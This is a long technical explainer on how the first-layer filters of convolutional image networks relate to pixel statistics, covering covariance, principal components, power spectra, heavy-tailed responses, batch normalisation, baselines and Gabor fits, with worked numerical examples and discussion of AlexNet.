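# Comparing First-Layer Convolutional Activations with the Pixel Statistics of Images

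## First-layer filters and the statistics of pixels

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, most common in image recognition, that applies small arrays of learned weights, called filters, at every position of its input. The network stacks filters in layers. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs, such as class labels, come close to the correct ones. In many trained networks, the first-layer filters look like small edges, stripes and blobs of colour. These filters act directly on pixels, so researchers can compare them with the statistics of the images: how much pixels vary, and how well one pixel predicts its neighbour. The comparison shows how much of a filter's behaviour follows from the images alone.

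### One filter, applied everywhere

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A 3×3×3 filter, which is three pixels high, three wide and three colour channels deep, has 27 weights, written as a vector w. At any one position it covers a patch of 27 pixel values, written x. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, sums the products to get the dot product w·x, and adds one more learned number, the bias b. The result, w·x + b, is the filter's response to that patch. The network then moves the filter by one pixel and applies the same 28 numbers to the new patch, and repeating this across the image is called convolution.

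Suppose the nine weights in the filter's left column (three rows, three channels) are −1, the nine in the middle are 0, the nine on the right are +1, and the bias is −1. If a patch has values of 0.2 on the left, 0.5 in the middle and 0.8 on the right in every channel, the right column contributes 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 and the left column contributes −9 × 0.2 = −1.8, so the response is 7.2 − 1.8 − 1 = 4.4. The response is −6.4 for the mirror image of this patch and −1 for a uniform patch of any brightness.

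Most networks then pass the response through a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the example, the activations are 4.4, 0 and 0, so the ReLU erases the difference between the mirrored edge and the blank patch. The activations at all positions form a new grid, the activation map, which is slightly smaller than the image unless the network pads the borders. In teaching slides from the University of California, Santa Barbara, a 5×5×3 filter applied to a 64×64 image gives a 60×60 map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 such maps.

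The first layer is easier to study than the rest. Its response is linear in the pixels, apart from the constant b, so the mathematics of linear systems applies without approximation. Chowers and Weiss (2022) give this as their reason for starting with the first layer in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* The first layer's weights also have the shape of an image patch, so they can be printed as a small picture. In *Looking at parameters*, Fleuret prints the 32 first-layer filters of LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, and finds edge-like patterns in different orientations. LeNet's second-layer filters have 32 channels each, and their input is the first layer's activations, after the nonlinearity. Fleuret can still print these filters but judges them harder to interpret.

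### Means, covariances and principal components

To describe the pixels, take a large number of patches of the filter's own size from the training images. The mean patch μ holds the average value at each of the 27 places. The variance at a place is the average squared deviation from that mean, and the covariance between two places is the average product of their deviations, positive when the two values tend to rise and fall together. The patch covariance S is the 27×27 table of all these numbers:

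S = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ],

where E stands for the average over patches. In photographs the entries off the diagonal are large, because nearby pixels usually have similar values. Television engineers built the first models of images on this fact in the 1950s, according to Simoncelli (2008), in *Capturing Visual Image Properties with Probabilistic Models*. The similarity also reaches a long way. Chowers and Weiss measured the correlation between the colour values at two positions in the images of two standard collections, and at a distance of ten pixels it was still above 0.5.

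The principal components of the patches are the eigenvectors u of S, which satisfy Su = λu, where λ is the variance of the patches along u. The first component is the direction of greatest variance. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the projections of a patch on different components are uncorrelated. For example, if two neighbouring grey pixels each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the first component is their sum, (1, 1)/√2, with variance 1.9, and the second is their difference, (1, −1)/√2, with variance 0.1. The average of the two pixels therefore accounts for 95% of the total variance, and their difference, which is large at an edge, accounts for the other 5%.

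### Why the components look like waves

Image statistics are stationary when they are the same at every position. The covariance of two pixels then depends only on the offset between them. Stationarity determines the form of the principal components, whatever the images show.

Imagine four pixels on a ring. Each has variance 1, a covariance of 0.9 with its two neighbours and 0.85 with the pixel opposite. The components, before scaling to unit length, are:

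| Pattern around the ring | Cycles | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 3.65 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 | 0.15 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 | 0.15 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 0.05 |

These patterns are sampled waves: a constant, a cosine, a sine and the fastest alternation possible with four pixels. Other covariances would change the variances in the last column, but the same four patterns would still be the components. The cosine and the sine have equal variance, so any mixture of them is an equally good component, and the position of the wave's peaks (its phase) is arbitrary.

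*Stationarity* (2020), a chapter of New York University course notes, gives the general proof. Shifting a sinusoid, in complex notation, only multiplies it by a constant. Multiplying a signal by a stationary covariance matrix adds up shifted copies of the signal, each weighted by the covariance at that shift. A sinusoid therefore comes out as the same sinusoid, rescaled, so it is an eigenvector of the matrix. The scale factor is the variance at that frequency. The power spectrum lists these variances for all frequencies, so for stationary images it holds the same information as the covariance.

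The proof assumes that images wrap around at their edges, but photographs don't. Researchers at NYU found that the covariance of whole images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs, was nearly stationary away from the borders. Pixels near the borders had longer-range correlations, since many of the pictures show one central object on a plain background. The components still looked sinusoidal, with some extra structure. Small patches taken from random positions are closer to stationary than whole images, because each pixel position in the patch samples almost the same parts of the photographs. But the patches don't wrap around at their edges either, so their components are only approximately sinusoidal.

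In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) base their theory of image learning on the same assumption, stationarity. They checked one of its consequences on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the powers at 32 randomly chosen frequencies were almost uncorrelated. They also note that stationarity fails for collections of centred face photographs, where the eyes are always in about the same place.

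### Why power falls with frequency

Stationarity does not explain why slow waves have so much more variance than fast ones. In photographs the power at spatial frequency k follows, to a good approximation, the law

P(k) ∝ k^(−α), with α close to 2,

so that doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese (2012), in *Dead leaves and the dirty ground*, report that the exponent varies slightly from image to image, and a little between land and underwater scenes. Simoncelli derives the form of the law from scale invariance. If enlarging or shrinking an image leaves its covariance statistics the same up to a constant factor, a power law is the only spectrum possible. The assumption has to break down at the size of a pixel and at the size of the whole image.

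An older explanation for the scale invariance of images is that they contain edges, since a single sharp edge has a 1/k² spectrum. A rival explanation is based on the sizes of objects. Two pixels tend to agree when they lie on the same object, so how correlation falls with distance depends on how many objects are large enough to cover both. Daniel Ruderman worked this out in the 1990s for "dead leaves" images, which consist of opaque discs of random brightness dropped on top of one another. If the disc diameters s are distributed as s^(−(3+η)), the correlation at distance q falls as q^(−η) and the power as k^(−(2−η)).

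Zylberberg and colleagues extended the calculation to partly transparent discs, whose edges are softer or almost absent. When disc sizes followed a power law, transparency only multiplied the spectrum by a constant. Discs of a single size gave no power-law spectrum, even when opaque, because pixels more than a diameter apart are uncorrelated. Simulations by Hsiao and Milane had already shown that occlusion is neither necessary nor sufficient for a power-law spectrum. Mammograms, in which tissue is translucent, also have one. Object size is therefore the better explanation, and *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) still gives it as the standard account.

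### What covariance omits

Many different sets of images can have the same covariance. Simoncelli shows this by generating random images from a Gaussian distribution with a 1/k² spectrum. These images have the same correlations as photographs, but they always look like clouds. The phases of their component waves are unrelated, whereas an edge requires waves of many frequencies to line up at one place. The power spectrum gives the strength of each wave but not where its peaks fall.

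Higher-order statistics go beyond pairs of pixels. Some of them show up in the responses of small filters whose weights sum to zero. On photographs, most of these responses are close to zero, but a few are very large, far more than would be expected from a Gaussian with the same variance. This happens because photographs consist of smooth regions with sudden lines and edges between them. Simoncelli fits the responses c with a density proportional to exp(−|c/s|^p), which is Gaussian when p = 2, and typically finds p between 0.4 and 0.8.

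Torralba and Weiss, however, found that the values at most frequencies in CIFAR-10 are close to Gaussian. The two results are compatible because a wave that spans the whole image sums contributions from every pixel, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian, while a small filter either lands on an edge or misses it. Covariance gives the variance of first-layer responses, but because the filters are small, it leaves out much of the distribution's shape.

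### The components of ImageNet patches

Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, computed the components for 3.1 million patches drawn at random positions from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each patch was 11×11 pixels, the size used in the first layer of AlexNet, the network that made convolutional networks dominant in image recognition after 2012. A patch has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 values, and each component is itself an 11×11 colour picture with positive and negative parts.

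Most of the first 15 components are patterns of light and dark, and later ones have higher spatial frequencies, as stationarity and the falling spectrum predict. The others vary in colour along two axes, blue to orange and green to violet. Red, green and blue values mostly rise and fall together, so their common part, brightness, accounts for most of the variance, leaving two directions of colour difference. Torralba and Weiss describe nearly the same division for natural images in general, with grey, red-green and blue-yellow channels.

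The blue-orange axis accounts for more variance than the green-violet one. Alsallakh and colleagues give no percentages for the patches, but they do for a separate analysis of whole objects, cropped and shrunk to 40×40 pixels. In that analysis, overall brightness accounted for about 24% of the variance, blue-orange for 3.3% and green-violet for 1.24%. In the same kind of analysis on Places365, a collection of scenes, horizontal bands ranked higher and the green-violet axis dropped out of the first 15. The colour filters that AlexNet learned from ImageNet largely follow the two colour axes of the ImageNet patches.

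### Which pixels to compare

All these statistics depend on how the pixels were prepared. Camera software usually makes pixel values a nonlinear function of the light, so Simoncelli worked from raw sensor readings and took their logarithms. Networks also normalise their input, typically by subtracting the average of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation. The subtraction changes only the mean, but the division also changes the principal components. For example, if two channels have variances 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1, the first component weights them in the ratio 1 to 0.30 before the division and equally after it.

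The effect of a filter weight depends on how the pixels are scaled, since a weight of 1 on a value already divided by 2 is a weight of one half on the original. A comparison between filters and pixel statistics is therefore sound only if the statistics are computed on the pixels that the network receives, after resizing and normalisation. Subtracting the mean can also matter, because Chowers and Weiss define their components through averages of xxᵀ without removing the mean patch. These averages equal the covariance S only when the mean is zero. On unnormalised pixels, whose values are all positive, the first component would largely reflect average brightness.

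### Three separate questions

Given the right pixels, one can work out what a filter responds to from its weights and the images, without knowing how the network was trained. To find out why training produced the filter, an experimenter has to change the training images, the labels or the starting weights and see whether the filter changes too. Testing whether the network needs the filter means replacing it and measuring how well the network then performs.

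Training can change the first layer consistently without improving performance much. Chowers and Weiss trained VGG networks, a standard design, on CIFAR-10 and found that the first layer reliably moved away from its random starting weights and towards a preference for intermediate spatial frequencies. When they froze the first layer at random weights and trained only the layers above it, the deeper networks performed almost as well as when all layers were trained.

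## What pixel statistics already determine about activations

The mean and covariance of the image patches are enough to calculate the mean and variance of any first-layer filter's response without running the network. The calculation is the same for trained and random filters, so it gives the level of activation to expect from the images alone.

### The mean and variance of a response

Averaging is a linear operation, so the mean response to a set of patches equals the response to the mean patch μ:

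E[w·x + b] = w·μ + b.

Patches from random positions in photographs have nearly the same average colour at every pixel. If a filter's weights sum to zero within each colour channel, w·μ is close to zero, so the mean response is close to the bias. For example, the 3×3×3 edge filter with columns of −1, 0 and +1 and a bias of −1 has a mean response of about −1 on any such collection of patches.

For a single patch, the response differs from its mean by w·(x − μ). The square of this difference is wᵀ(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀw, and averaging over patches turns the middle part into the patch covariance S:

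Var(w·x + b) = wᵀSw.

The bias shifts all responses equally, so it doesn't affect their variance. Doubling the weights quadruples the variance. By the same steps, the covariance between the responses of two filters w and v to the same patch is wᵀSv.

In terms of the principal components uᵢ and their variances λᵢ, the response variance is Σᵢ λᵢ(w·uᵢ)². For stationary images the components are waves, and the formula becomes

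Var = Σₖ |W(k)|² P(k),

up to a constant that depends on the Fourier convention. Here W(k) is the filter's gain, the factor by which it scales a wave of frequency k, and P(k) is the power of the images at that frequency. The sum leaves out k = 0 if P includes the mean.

In the earlier example of four pixels on a ring, the waves have variances 3.65, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.05. The filter (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 has squared projections of 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 on these waves, so its response variance is 0.0375 + 0.0375 + 0.025 = 0.1. The direct calculation from the covariances, (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9)/2, gives the same number.

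Since the power in photographs falls roughly as 1/k², a filter tuned to a narrow band at twice the frequency has about a quarter of the response variance, and half the standard deviation, of a filter with the same norm at the lower frequency. (The norm is the length of the weight vector.)

### Two pixels, two filters

The two grey pixels from earlier each have variance 1, their covariance is 0.9, and we assume their mean is 0. Their two principal components, used as filters of length 1, are a sum filter with response variance 1.9 and a difference filter with response variance 0.1.

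The distribution of activations depends on the whole distribution of the responses. If the pixels are Gaussian, the responses are too. In that case, if the responses have mean m and standard deviation σ, the ReLU output is positive for a fraction Φ(m/σ) of the patches, and the mean activation is mΦ(m/σ) + σφ(m/σ), where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. For m = 0, the mean activation is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

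| | Sum filter | Difference filter |
|---|---|---|
| Response variance | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Mean activation, bias 0 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Patches with positive activation, bias 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Mean activation, bias −0.5 | 0.34 | 0.008 |
| Patches with positive activation, bias −0.5 | 36% | 6% |

With no bias, the sum filter's mean activation is about four times that of the difference filter. A bias of −0.5 on both raises the ratio to more than 40, because 0.5 is small compared with the sum filter's usual responses but large compared with the difference filter's. Neither filter was trained, so a strong or rare activation need not reflect anything learned. Someone who saw only the activations might still conclude that the sum filter matters more to the network, or that the difference filter has become a specialised detector.

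### Mean activations in AlexNet's first layer

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) measured mean activations in four networks based on AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. For each of the 96 first-layer channels, the researchers averaged the activation after the ReLU over the validation images and all 55×55 positions.

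Filters for low spatial frequencies had much higher mean activations than filters for high ones. The most active channel had a mean between 98 and 130, depending on the network, and single activations often exceeded 2,000. Li and colleagues say the likely cause is the 1/f spectrum of natural images. The variance formula predicts this effect for filters of similar norm. A stricter test would calculate w·μ + b and wᵀSw for all 96 filters and measure how much of the variation in activation they account for.

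The exact ranking, however, differed between networks. The two most active filters in one network responded to uniform black and uniform light blue, but two of the other networks had no such filter among their top eight. The most active edge filter was horizontal in two networks and vertical in the other two. Some of this variation is expected because horizontal and vertical edge filters of the same frequency have fairly similar response variances, so a small difference in norm or bias can reverse their order. Pixel statistics therefore explain the general trend from low to high frequencies much better than they explain the rank of a particular filter.

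The size of these differences also affects comparisons between networks. Before training a linear map to predict one network's activations from another's, Li and colleagues gave every channel the same standard deviation. Otherwise the few channels with large activations would have dominated the prediction error, and the map could have scored well while predicting the others poorly.

### What batch normalisation changes

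AlexNet did not have batch normalisation, a step that many later convolutional networks apply between the filter and the ReLU. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) divides it into two steps, the first of which fixes the mean and variance of each layer's inputs. In a convolutional layer, the network calculates the mean and standard deviation of each channel over a batch of training images and all positions. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. For a large batch, the result is approximately

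γ · w·(x − μ)/√(wᵀSw) + β.

The bias b cancels, and so does the norm of w, because doubling w doubles both the numerator and the denominator. In the two-pixel example with γ = 1 and β = 0, both filters now have a mean activation of 0.40. With β = −0.5, both are active for 31% of the patches, so the difference that came from the images is gone. If one channel of such a network is still much stronger or more often active than another, this is usually because training gave them different values of γ and β.

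The weights printed from such a network can mislead for the same reason. The next layer effectively receives the response of the filter γw/√(wᵀSw). When γ = 1, this scaling multiplies the difference filter by 3.2 and the sum filter by 0.73, so it also amplifies the noise in the difference filter's response. If each pixel carries independent noise with variance 0.01, the noise accounts for 10% of the difference filter's response variance and about 0.5% of the sum filter's, but normalisation gives both responses the same variance.

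Batch normalisation divides a channel's responses to all patches by the same number. It therefore leaves the correlations between channels unchanged, except possibly in sign, and preserves the shape of each channel's distribution. *Shaping the distribution of neural responses with interneurons* (2024) points out that normalising the variance is enough to rescale an oriented filter's responses to photographs, but reshaping the heavy tails of those responses takes an adaptive nonlinear step.

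### Heavy tails without training

The formulas for the mean and variance hold for any distribution of patches, but the activations in the table were calculated for a Gaussian. Simoncelli found that the responses of small zero-sum filters to photographs have heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning more very large values. The kurtosis of a response, E[(r − m)⁴]/σ⁴, measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for any Gaussian.

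Untrained filters can produce heavy tails, even when they don't look like edges. Zeng, Lu and Borji (2017), in *Statistics of deep generated images*, made three 8×8 filters from random numbers, subtracted the mean weight from each and applied them to ImageNet photographs. Averaged over 12,800 images, the kurtosis was above 3 for all three filters and about 5.7 to 5.9 for two of them. A density proportional to exp(−|r/s|) has a kurtosis of 6, so these values fit well with *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010), which gives an exponent near 1 for the differences between neighbouring points in natural images.

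High kurtosis is also a poor sign that an image is realistic. Zeng and colleagues applied the same three filters to cartoon frames and found kurtosis values of about 8.0, 7.5 and 5.2. For images from a variational autoencoder, an early type of image generator, the values were between 11 and 16, although people can easily tell such images from photographs.

One explanation is simply that contrast varies from place to place. Suppose that four fifths of the patches come from smooth regions, where the response variance is half the average, and one fifth come from busy regions, where it is three times the average. Suppose also that the responses within each group are Gaussian. The overall variance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1 times the average, so wᵀSw is unchanged. But the kurtosis is 3 × (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9) = 6, close to what Zeng and colleagues measured, and responses beyond three standard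 deviations are six times as common as for a Gaussian.

With a bias of −0.5, the change in shape would also make the difference filter active for 4.6% of patches instead of 5.7%, but raise its mean activation by about 50%. Estimates that use only the covariance are therefore least reliable for filters with small response variance and a negative bias, because these filters are active only in the tail of the response distribution.

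*Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) examined the colours of single pixels after whitening (also called sphering), which removes correlations and gives all directions in colour space equal variance. The distribution had slightly lighter tails than a Gaussian along the axis from dark to light and heavier tails across the colour directions, by an amount that depended on the hue. The pattern appeared in data from different investigators and cameras. A colour filter can therefore respond rarely but strongly even after its variance has been scaled to match that of a brightness filter. Measuring these tails accurately takes more than a few tens of thousands of pixels.

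### Sparse activations

Researchers call a channel sparse if it is inactive or weak for most inputs and strong for a few. One common measure, lifetime sparseness, is 1 − (E[a])²/E[a²] for activations a over many inputs. It is 0 for a channel that always gives the same activation and approaches 1 for one that is almost never active.

For Gaussian responses with mean zero, the ReLU alone produces a lifetime sparseness of 1 − 1/π, or 0.68, whatever the filter. Adding the bias of −0.5 from the two-pixel example raises the sparseness to 0.78 for the sum filter and 0.97 for the difference filter. Neither filter is trained, and in this case the images don't have heavy tails.

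Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas*, found some sparseness in every layer of AlexNet and VGG, though neither network was trained to be sparse. They attributed it partly to the ReLU, because activations were much less sparse in a version of AlexNet trained with a sigmoid instead. A claim that training made a first-layer channel sparse therefore needs a comparison with an untrained filter that has the same nonlinearity and a similar ratio of bias to standard deviation.

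### Uncorrelated but dependent

Two responses can have zero covariance and still be dependent. In the two-pixel example, wᵀSv = 0 for the sum and difference filters, so their responses are independent if the pixels are Gaussian. In photographs, the responses are still dependent because a busy region tends to produce strong responses in many filters at once.

Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe this with a Gaussian scale mixture. The model writes a group of responses as X = VG, where G is a vector of Gaussian variables and V is a positive random variable they all share. One can think of V as the local contrast. If two components of G are independent with variance 1, the corresponding responses are uncorrelated, but their squares have covariance E[V⁴] − (E[V²])², which is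 zero only if V is constant.

In the example above, V² is 0.5 for smooth patches and 3 for busy ones. The covariance of the squared responses is 2 − 1 = 1, and their correlation is 0.2. If one response is more than two standard deviations from zero, the patch has a 93% probability of being busy, and the expected variance of the other response is 2.8 instead of 1. The sign of the other response is still impossible to predict.

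Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz found such dependence in AlexNet's first layer, between the responses of one filter at neighbouring positions. They then fitted a model that divides the responses by an estimate of their shared contrast, but only where it infers that neighbouring responses are dependent. This division greatly reduced the correlation between squared responses, so variation in local contrast accounts for much of the dependence.

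The original AlexNet included a simpler step of this kind, local response normalisation. It divides each activation by (2 + 10⁻⁴Σa²)^0.75, where the sum runs over five neighbouring channels at the same position. If all five activations are 10, the divisor is 1.7, and if all five are 100, it is 4.3, so a tenfold increase in activation becomes a fourfold increase after normalisation. The divisor changes from patch to patch, unlike in batch normalisation, so this step can alter both the tails and the dependence between channels.

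### Baselines for a comparison

Much of a filter's behaviour follows from the images, the norm and the ReLU, so a measurement on a trained filter means little by itself. Three kinds of baseline separate these influences.

| Baseline | What stays the same | Conclusion if the result also stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random filters of equal norm | The images, the filter size and the norm | The result does not depend on what training did to the filter's pattern |
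| Filters with matched spectra | The images, the norm and the response variance | The filter's frequency preference is enough, without its particular shape |
| Gaussian or phase-randomised images | The filter and the power spectrum of the images | The covariance of the pixels is enough, without edges or other structure |

Random filters of equal norm are the easiest to make. Averaged over all directions of w, their response variance is the squared norm times the average of the λᵢ. In the two-pixel example this is 1, and 95% of it comes from the sum of the pixels, so a typical random filter mostly measures local brightness. Chowers and Weiss found that an untrained first layer is almost equally sensitive to all principal components and that its outputs are almost as correlated across positions as the pixels themselves. When comparing a random filter with an edge filter, it is fairer to first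 subtract the random filter's mean weight, as Zeng and colleagues did, and then rescale the filter to the same norm.

Even then, a trained filter may differ from a random one only because it prefers certain frequencies. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2020), in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2*, suggest that random weights capture texture statistics poorly because they select frequencies poorly. Comparing the trained filter with one that has the same spectrum removes this difference. Writing the trained filter as the sum of its components, Σᵢ(w·uᵢ)uᵢ, and flipping the sign of each term at random produces such a filter. The norm and the response variance stay exactly the same because they depend only on the squares (w·uᵢ)², but the new filter usually no longer looks like an edge. If it gives the same kurtosis or sparseness as the trained filter, the edge shape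 did not cause them. The bias may need a correction when the mean patch is not zero, because the flips can change w·μ.

Surrogate images change the input to a filter while keeping the filter fixed. One method draws Gaussian patches with mean μ and covariance S, which give every filter the same mean response and variance as the photographs but no heavy tails. Another takes the Fourier transform of each photograph, keeps the amplitude of every frequency and randomises the phases. This preserves each photograph's overall contrast but mostly removes the differences between its smooth and busy regions. Comparing the two methods shows how much of a heavy tail comes from contrast differences between images and how much from structure within them. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* describes a more elaborate procedure that starts from white noise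 and adjusts it until chosen statistics match those of a photograph. Matching the spectrum alone gives "noise" images, and adding joint statistics of simulated visual neurons gives images that often look much more like the original texture.

Laskar and colleagues tested a variant of AlexNet on such images, using 225 synthetic textures from 15 families and 225 noise images with matched spectra. For each unit, they calculated the modulation index (t − n)/(t + n), where t and n are its responses to textures and to noise. The mean index was −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second, so the test could detect a preference for textures. With random weights in both layers, the means were −0.02 and 0.01. Zhuang and colleagues ran a similar test with 25 texture families and also found a mean index close to zero in the first block of layers of AlexNet and VGG.

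An index of −0.04 means the first layer responded about 8% less to the textures than to the noise. Heavy tails could produce a difference of this size. In the example with smooth and busy patches, the mean activation at zero bias is 9% lower than for Gaussian responses with the same variance, which gives an index of about −0.05. The match is only rough because Laskar and colleagues measured the outputs after max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, and after local response normalisation.

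## Reading a filter from its weights

The weights and bias determine a first-layer filter's response to every possible patch, so researchers can study the filter without running the network on photographs. They display the weights as an image, take the weights' Fourier transform, measure the filter's response to artificial stripes, or fit a Gabor function, a standard formula for a small patch of stripes. Each method hides different information about the filter.

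### Printing the weights

Filter weights, unlike pixel values, can be negative, so a picture of a filter depends on how the weights are converted to brightness. Take a grey filter with weights −1, 0 and 3. One convention maps the smallest weight to black (0) and the largest to white (255). The zero weight then comes out at 64, a dark grey that looks like a negative weight. Another convention divides by the largest absolute weight and makes zero mid-grey, so the three weights become 85, 128 and 255, with negative weights always darker than mid-grey and positive weights always lighter.

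Colours need similar care. A filter with weights of −1, −1 and +1 on red, green and blue prints as blue. Its response rises with blue but falls with red and green, so a white pixel lowers it by 1. "Blue minus yellow" describes the filter better than "blue". Alsallakh and colleagues avoid this confusion for principal components by printing two pictures, one of the positive values and one of the negative values with their signs reversed. This also works for filters.

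They also scaled each of AlexNet's filters separately to bring out its colours. This hides each filter's norm, so a filter with weights a thousand times smaller than its neighbour's looks just as bold.

### Fourier transforms and gratings

The Fourier transform of a filter is

W(k) = Σₚ w(p) e^(ik·p),

where p runs over the positions in the filter and k is a spatial frequency with a direction. Its magnitude |W(k)| is the gain from the variance formula. To measure the gain directly, an experimenter can use gratings, which are stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. For a grating with amplitude c and phase φ, a filter whose weights sum to zero has the response

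c |W(k)| cos(φ + arg W(k)) + b.

In neuroscience, a tuning curve plots a cell's response against one property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of the stripes. For a linear filter, the tuning curve is a slice through |W(k)|, so testing the filter with gratings adds no information beyond its Fourier transform.

The ReLU complicates this. For vertical stripes, the earlier 3×3×3 edge filter with columns of −1, 0 and +1 and a bias of −1 has a gain of 18|sin k|, which is largest when the stripes repeat every four pixels. The table shows the largest activation over all phases as these stripes turn away from the vertical.

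| Rotation of the stripes | Activation, amplitude 0.3 | Activation, amplitude 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 30° | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 60° | 0.8 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

At 30°, the activation is still 74% of its maximum for the strong stripes but only 52% for the weak ones. The filter seems more selective at low contrast because the negative bias removes the lower part of the curve. A published tuning width is therefore hard to interpret without the contrast of the gratings, unless it was measured before the ReLU.

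Someone also has to choose which property to vary. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) automates this choice by finding the stimulus attributes that account for much of the activation variance in a group of units. The method recovered the known attributes of an artificial set of Gabor filters and was then applied to the first two layers of InceptionV1, a Google image classifier.

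### Gabor functions

A Gabor function is a sinusoid multiplied by a Gaussian window:

g(x, y) = A exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) cos(2πfx′ + φ),

x′ = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ,

y′ = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Amplitude |
| x₀, y₀ | Centre of the window |
| θ | Direction across the stripes |
| f | Cycles per pixel |
| φ | Phase, the position of the stripes in the window |
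| σ₁, σ₂ | Width of the window across and along the stripes |

When φ = 0, the function is even and looks like a bright bar with darker flanks. When φ = 90°, it is odd, bright on one side and dark on the other, like an edge. The product fσ₁ sets the number of visible stripes. If it is close to zero and φ = 0, the function is a plain blob. A good Gabor fit therefore doesn't prove that a filter is oriented, and establishing that also requires checking the fitted f and σ₁.

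A program fits the function by adjusting its eight parameters to minimise the squared difference between g and the weights. The search can stop at a poor solution, so it helps to start from several frequencies. *GaborNet* (2019), which trains the parameters of Gabor filters directly, starts from wavelengths of 4, 5.7, 8 pixels and so on. Because a Gabor function has only one channel, fitting it to a filter on a colour image, which has three, requires either a grey version of the filter or a separate fit for each channel.

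The Gabor shape seems to be sufficient for many networks. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) reports that networks restricted to Gabor filters in their early layers came close to standard accuracy on several datasets and sometimes exceeded it. But this result doesn't show that freely trained filters are Gabor functions.

### How selection improves the fit

Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, fitted Gabor functions to 64 filters of 7×7 weights from a network trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They report a mean correlation of 92.61% between the filters and their fits, but this mean covers only the 48 filters with the highest correlations. Leaving out the others was reasonable because the researchers wanted an orientation for each filter to study the connections between filters. They also state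 that some filters were neither Gabor-like nor Gaussian-like.

The figure is still too high to describe the whole layer. If the 16 omitted filters had a mean correlation of 0.7, the mean for all 64 would be 0.87; if theirs were 0.5, it would be 0.82. Even among the selected filters, a correlation of 0.926 means that the fit accounts for only about 86% of the variance of the weights.

The architecture helped too. Bertoni and colleagues put an extra layer with a single 11×11 filter in front of the 64, and this filter learned a round centre-surround pattern. Plain blobs appeared among the 64 filters, alongside oriented ones, only when the researchers removed this layer. With the extra layer, the 64 filters, each 7×7, act on its output instead of on pixels. If we ignore the ReLU between the two layers, each combined filter on the pixels is 17×17, and its shape differs from the 7×7 pattern in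 the published picture.

Flexible functions can also fit noise. A linear model with eight free parameters explains on average 8/49 of the variance in the weights of a random 7×7 filter, a correlation of about 0.4. For a random 3×3 filter, the share is 8/9, a correlation of 0.94. A Gabor function is not linear in its parameters, so these numbers are only a guide, but a high correlation for a 3×3 filter is still weak evidence. A fair report would include the correlations of all filters and those of random filters fitted in the same way.

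### The best input is the filter itself

Feature visualisation is a popular way to study units deep in a network. A program starts with noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the unit's activation. In the first layer the result is known in advance. For patches of a fixed norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that

w·x ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x‖,

with equality only when x is a positive multiple of w. The patch that maximises the response is therefore the filter's own pattern. The optimisation follows the same route, since the gradient of w·x with respect to x is w at every step.

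If the program limits each pixel to values from 0 to 1 instead of fixing the norm, the best patch has 1 wherever the weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. This patch has harsher colours than the filter and contains less information, because it keeps only the signs of the weights.

In deeper layers, the gradient changes as ReLUs switch on and off, so the result of optimisation isn't obvious from any single set of weights. Even there, according to *Feature Visualization*, optimisation generally gives just one extremely positive example, whereas searching a dataset gives examples across the whole range of activations.

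### AlexNet's 96 filters

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each with 11×11×3 weights and large enough to show several stripes. The printed filters include oriented edges and bars of various sizes, mostly grey, and blobs of colour. Alsallakh and colleagues note that the grey filters resemble Gabor functions. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* compares the whole set to the filter banks that computer vision researchers used to design by hand.

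The filters also fall into two groups for a reason unrelated to the images. Graphics processors had little memory in 2012, so Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton split AlexNet into two streams, and each processor stored and computed one half (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). They reported that the 48 filters in one stream were largely colour-agnostic and the 48 in the other largely colour-specific. This happened in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although the streams could swap roles.

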